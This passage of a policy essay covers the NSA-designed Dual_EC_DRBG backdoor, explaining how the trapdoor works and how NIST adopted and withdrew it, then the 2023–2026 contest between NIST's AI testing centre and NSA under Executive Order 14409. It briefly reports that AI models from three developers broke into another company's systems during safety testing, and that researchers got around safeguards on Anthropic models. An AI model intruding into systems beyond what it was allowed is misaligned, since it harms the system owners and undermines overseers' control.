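3. The attacker multiplies R by d. Since dQ = P, the result is d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state.
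5. A few more bytes of output show which guess was correct, and the attacker can calculate all later output from s₂.

The attacker never needs to find s₁. Calculating d from the published points is infeasible, but whoever creates the points can know d by choosing a secret number e and publishing Q = eP. The number d is then the inverse of e in the curve's arithmetic. This Q looks like any other point. Deriving Q from a hash function by a public procedure would prevent this, because nobody would know the number linking Q to P.

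The standard also let users mix extra data into the state. In the 2006 version, this often blocked the attack if the attacker saw no more than 30 bytes of output. A March 2007 revision added another update of the state before the extra data went in, which made the attack work again. The attacker still had to guess any extra data. The revision's official purpose was to protect past output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker.

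They and other researchers tested the attack in 2014 on software that secures web connections. They did not know d for the official points, so they substituted points whose d they knew. With a cluster of 16 processors, they could break a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds. Connections that used another version took up to about an hour to break, and those that used Microsoft's library took up to three hours.

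### From adoption to withdrawal

NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG to an industry standards committee, whose work NIST adapted for its own standard. In October 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a committee member at the company Cygnacom, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was essentially the public key for "some random private key". He added that NSA had rejected a more open way of generating Q and had told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered.

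Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible trapdoor to the committee in 2005. NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST added instructions for generating other points but advised against using them, and its certification rules still required NSA's points.

In early 2006, academic cryptographers found that the generator's output was also measurably biased. Releasing fewer bits each time would have reduced the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use. NSA said this fix was unnecessary. NIST approved the generator unchanged in June 2006, as one of four in the standard.

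Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the trapdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Bruce Schneier then warned *Wired*'s readers not to use the generator. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret number, and kept the generator in the standard.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew the generator in 2014. By then more than 50 certified products included it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in RSA's BSAFE software.

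### The evidence about NSA's intent

It is well documented that NSA wrote the generator, chose its points, resisted changes to it and ran a wider programme to weaken commercial encryption. Whoever created the points could provably have kept d. But nobody has published d, and there is no public record of NSA using it, so the claim that NSA built the trapdoor on purpose remains an inference.

Richard George, a former technical director in NSA's security branch, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said NSA wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and did not mind if others used different points. His account does not explain why NSA told Johnson to keep quiet about a safer way of making Q, or why it would pay a company to make the generator its default. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that the generator was part of a deliberate attack on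 standards. Felten thought a trapdoor "highly likely". Lipner was more cautious and saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage in the history NIST presented. Felten and Bernstein have the better case, because NSA repeatedly opposed changes that would have closed the trapdoor with little downside.

There is much less evidence against the elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures in 2000. NSA chose the random-looking numbers, or seeds, that produced them. To plant a weakness, NSA would have needed to know of a class of weak curves that outside mathematicians had not discovered, and then try seeds until one produced such a curve. Felten could not rule this out, but Preneel reported that most experts believe the curves are sound.

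### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to examine how it wrote cryptographic standards, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. NIST staff told the experts that NIST had trusted NSA too much. They said they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

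This mistake was more likely because NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In a draft of the industry standard, Kelsey marked "the limit of my competence" and asked others for help, including "one of the NSA guys". Preneel judged NIST negligent but said he had too little information to tell whether it had been complicit. The experts worked quickly and did not see every document, partly because NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release. No one from NSA attended their main meeting.

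The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST be able to assess NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", using its own staff or help from outside cryptographers, but did not advise it to stop consulting NSA. The committee also wanted more technical staff, open competitions where appropriate, and a review of the legal duty to consult NSA, with changes wherever the duty hindered NIST's independence. Felten went further and argued that NIST should design standards so that nobody could hide a trapdoor in them. NIST would then not need to judge NSA's motives.

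NIST told the reviewers that it would now name NSA in any standard to which NSA contributed. It had previously left some of NSA's contributors unnamed, and not all of NSA's comments on drafts were public. NIST (2015) reported changes to its processes and investments in response to the review. In March 2016, NIST published final procedures for choosing algorithms and answering public comments.

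## 2023 to 2026: NIST, NSA and the testing of AI models

In November 2023 the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST, at President Joe Biden's direction, to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. NSA joined the work a year later, but NIST remained in charge. In June 2026 an executive order left NIST with an advisory role and gave NSA's director the power to decide which models are so capable at hacking that the government should examine them before release.

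### Voluntary testing under NIST

AISI could not require a company to submit a model. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which NIST would receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every leading company.

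In November 2024 AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NSA could contribute its expertise, but AISI, a civilian agency, chaired the taskforce. The members planned to develop tests together and to probe models for risks in fields such as nuclear security, biological weapons and hacking. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part.

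In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's Secretary of Commerce, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). But CAISI kept testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's policies (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations (a count of tests, not published reports), some of them on unreleased models, the Miami Herald reported.

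CAISI was small and politically vulnerable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from July 2026, put its funding for the year at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. In April the White House had removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. CAISI still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but companies and other agencies were not legally required to act on its findings.

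### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company withheld it from general release and gave about 150 organisations a preview so they could repair their systems. By May, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate such models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

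Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after rejecting an earlier version hours before a planned signing in May. The earlier version gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. They must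 consult several officials on this work, including the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

The Director of NSA then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. NIST is not on this list. The wording is ambiguous because the preceding sentence is about determining a threshold, not judging individual models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the Director decides which models meet the threshold. This is the more natural reading, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

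A company developing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Some press accounts wrongly describe them as the last 30 days before public release.

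The company can refuse to hand over the model, but it cannot stop NSA from classifying the model as covered. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind that decision. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". But the order attaches no legal consequences to the label, so its importance depends on what else officials do with it.

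Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep any powers they have under other laws. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue under the order if officials pressured it to delay a release.

### The order and the laws on federal computers

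The order does not conflict with FISMA, the law that replaced the 1987 Act. FISMA governs the security of federal information and systems, which normally do not include a private company's unreleased model. If a civilian agency later uses the model, NIST's standards apply to the agency's system. The order keeps the old division for government computers by assigning civilian systems to the Department of Homeland Security and national security systems to a separate committee. Congress had never decided which agency should test commercial AI, so the President was free to give NSA the larger role.

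Trump kept the same division when he replaced Directive 42, the 1990 directive that limited NSA's authority to national security systems. The replacement is National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*. The Director of NSA remains National Manager for these systems. He can issue emergency directives to agencies whose systems are under threat, and he sets minimum requirements for cryptography. A committee of officials from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and NSA makes the general rules. The Secretary of Commerce may only recommend an adviser to the committee, but NIST's standards are the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise.

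NSPM-12 gives NSA no authority over private AI models. It could affect the boundary between NIST and NSA in a smaller way, because a working group must settle which computers at civilian agencies count as national security systems. Any computer the group adds to this category would come under NSA's rules. But the group must apply the existing definition in federal law.

### Secrecy after the order

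On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Some officials felt the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

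The halt was partial. By autumn the centre had a new name, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. CAISSI has also published advice on handling security incidents and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, therefore overstates the halt when it says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But the public cannot learn how dangerous a new American model is from guidance on methods and a report on a Chinese model.

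The White House completed the voluntary framework in early August and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). At a meeting that month, officials did not let company representatives scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. That same week, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

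Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models." He did not say whether any company had given NSA an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or getting access in order to test the security of classified networks. The White House had already told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

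Control of the civilian centre was also moving towards the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader at the time. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had taken charge of White House AI policy in October (DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). His office oversees the intelligence agencies, including NSA.

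*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slowing them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, or say who had rejected them or under what authority. Some may be cases already in the news, because the administration had openly restricted two Anthropic models in June and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Companies may have agreed to any other delays, but section 3 gave officials no power to impose them.

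The same article describes a case that involved both of NSA's missions, breaking codes and protecting communications. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told NSA and NIST's testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. NSA then issued a public warning and guidance on moving to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. This served NSA's protective mission, but outsiders cannot tell whether its code-breakers also gained from what the companies disclosed.

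### Export controls on Anthropic

The Commerce Department, the civilian parent of NIST, also used compulsion. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The Congressional Research Service describes the result as a requirement to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

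CAISI had little influence over the decision. It appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's models to Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing.

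Officials could do this despite the order's language on licensing because their authority came from export law. The episode also makes the framework look less voluntary. A company that declines to share a model knows the government can restrict it by other means, and that an NSA label might give officials a reason to do so. Keeping NSA out of testing would not remove that pressure, since Commerce had its own power to act.

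### Bills to define the centre's role

As of July 2026, no statute set out CAISI's duties. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million for the centre and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer expects the bill to let the centre continue its present work with more stability. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself give it the lead over NSA.

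Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, with $100 million for the centre. The bill would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where the centre would license private auditors of AI models. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting business can conflict with safety. Members of Congress introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on 18 September.

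### The arguments over NSA's role

The case for NSA rests on its expertise and its access to classified intelligence. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the most advanced models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. NSA can also compare a model's abilities with what it knows about foreign hackers, using intelligence it could not share with an open laboratory. Even a critic, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts that there is a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) notes that publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect.

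But British experience suggests that a civilian agency can do much of this work if it has enough money. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Companies choose what these documents include, so they may have left out problems that CAISI reported privately. The British institute also works with intelligence agencies. It cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in 2025 it took on an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to NSA.

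Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the process can check NSA's decisions. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role. Smaller companies and researchers cannot learn where the threshold lies or whether NSA applies it consistently. Regulators of drugs and cars, by contrast, publish criteria and keep records that courts and experts can eventually review. Congress can still demand information that the order does not require NSA to volunteer, but the refusal to give Protect Democracy key documents supports her concern about public access. She is less convincing when she warns that foreign governments will not trust NSA to certify AI systems, because the order does not ask NSA to certify that any model is safe.

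NSA also has its own uses for the abilities it is judging. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has been experimenting with Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives NSA practical knowledge of what such models can do, but it could also give the agency an interest in early access that has little to do with protecting the public. The Defense Department, which includes NSA, has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models.

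Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wanted NSA and CAISI to work together. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) praised NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about insecure models. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 met part of this request. Publication is harder to defend when a report would show attackers how to use a model, but CAISI could omit those details and still publish its overall judgment.

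The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under the order, the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark, but NSA makes the final determination. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, NSA's parent department, so they would be less independent of it than of AI developers.

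The federation also wants NIST to consult NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This proposal would be easier to adopt, because the government can say what qualifies a hospital or bank for early access without revealing how it tests a model. It would also answer critics who told Nolan that a secret rulebook might let officials decide which companies get a head start.

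The history of NIST and NSA has played little part in this debate. Hickok, Budd and the Congressional Research Service all discuss the division of work between the two agencies without mentioning the 1987 Act or Dual_EC_DRBG.
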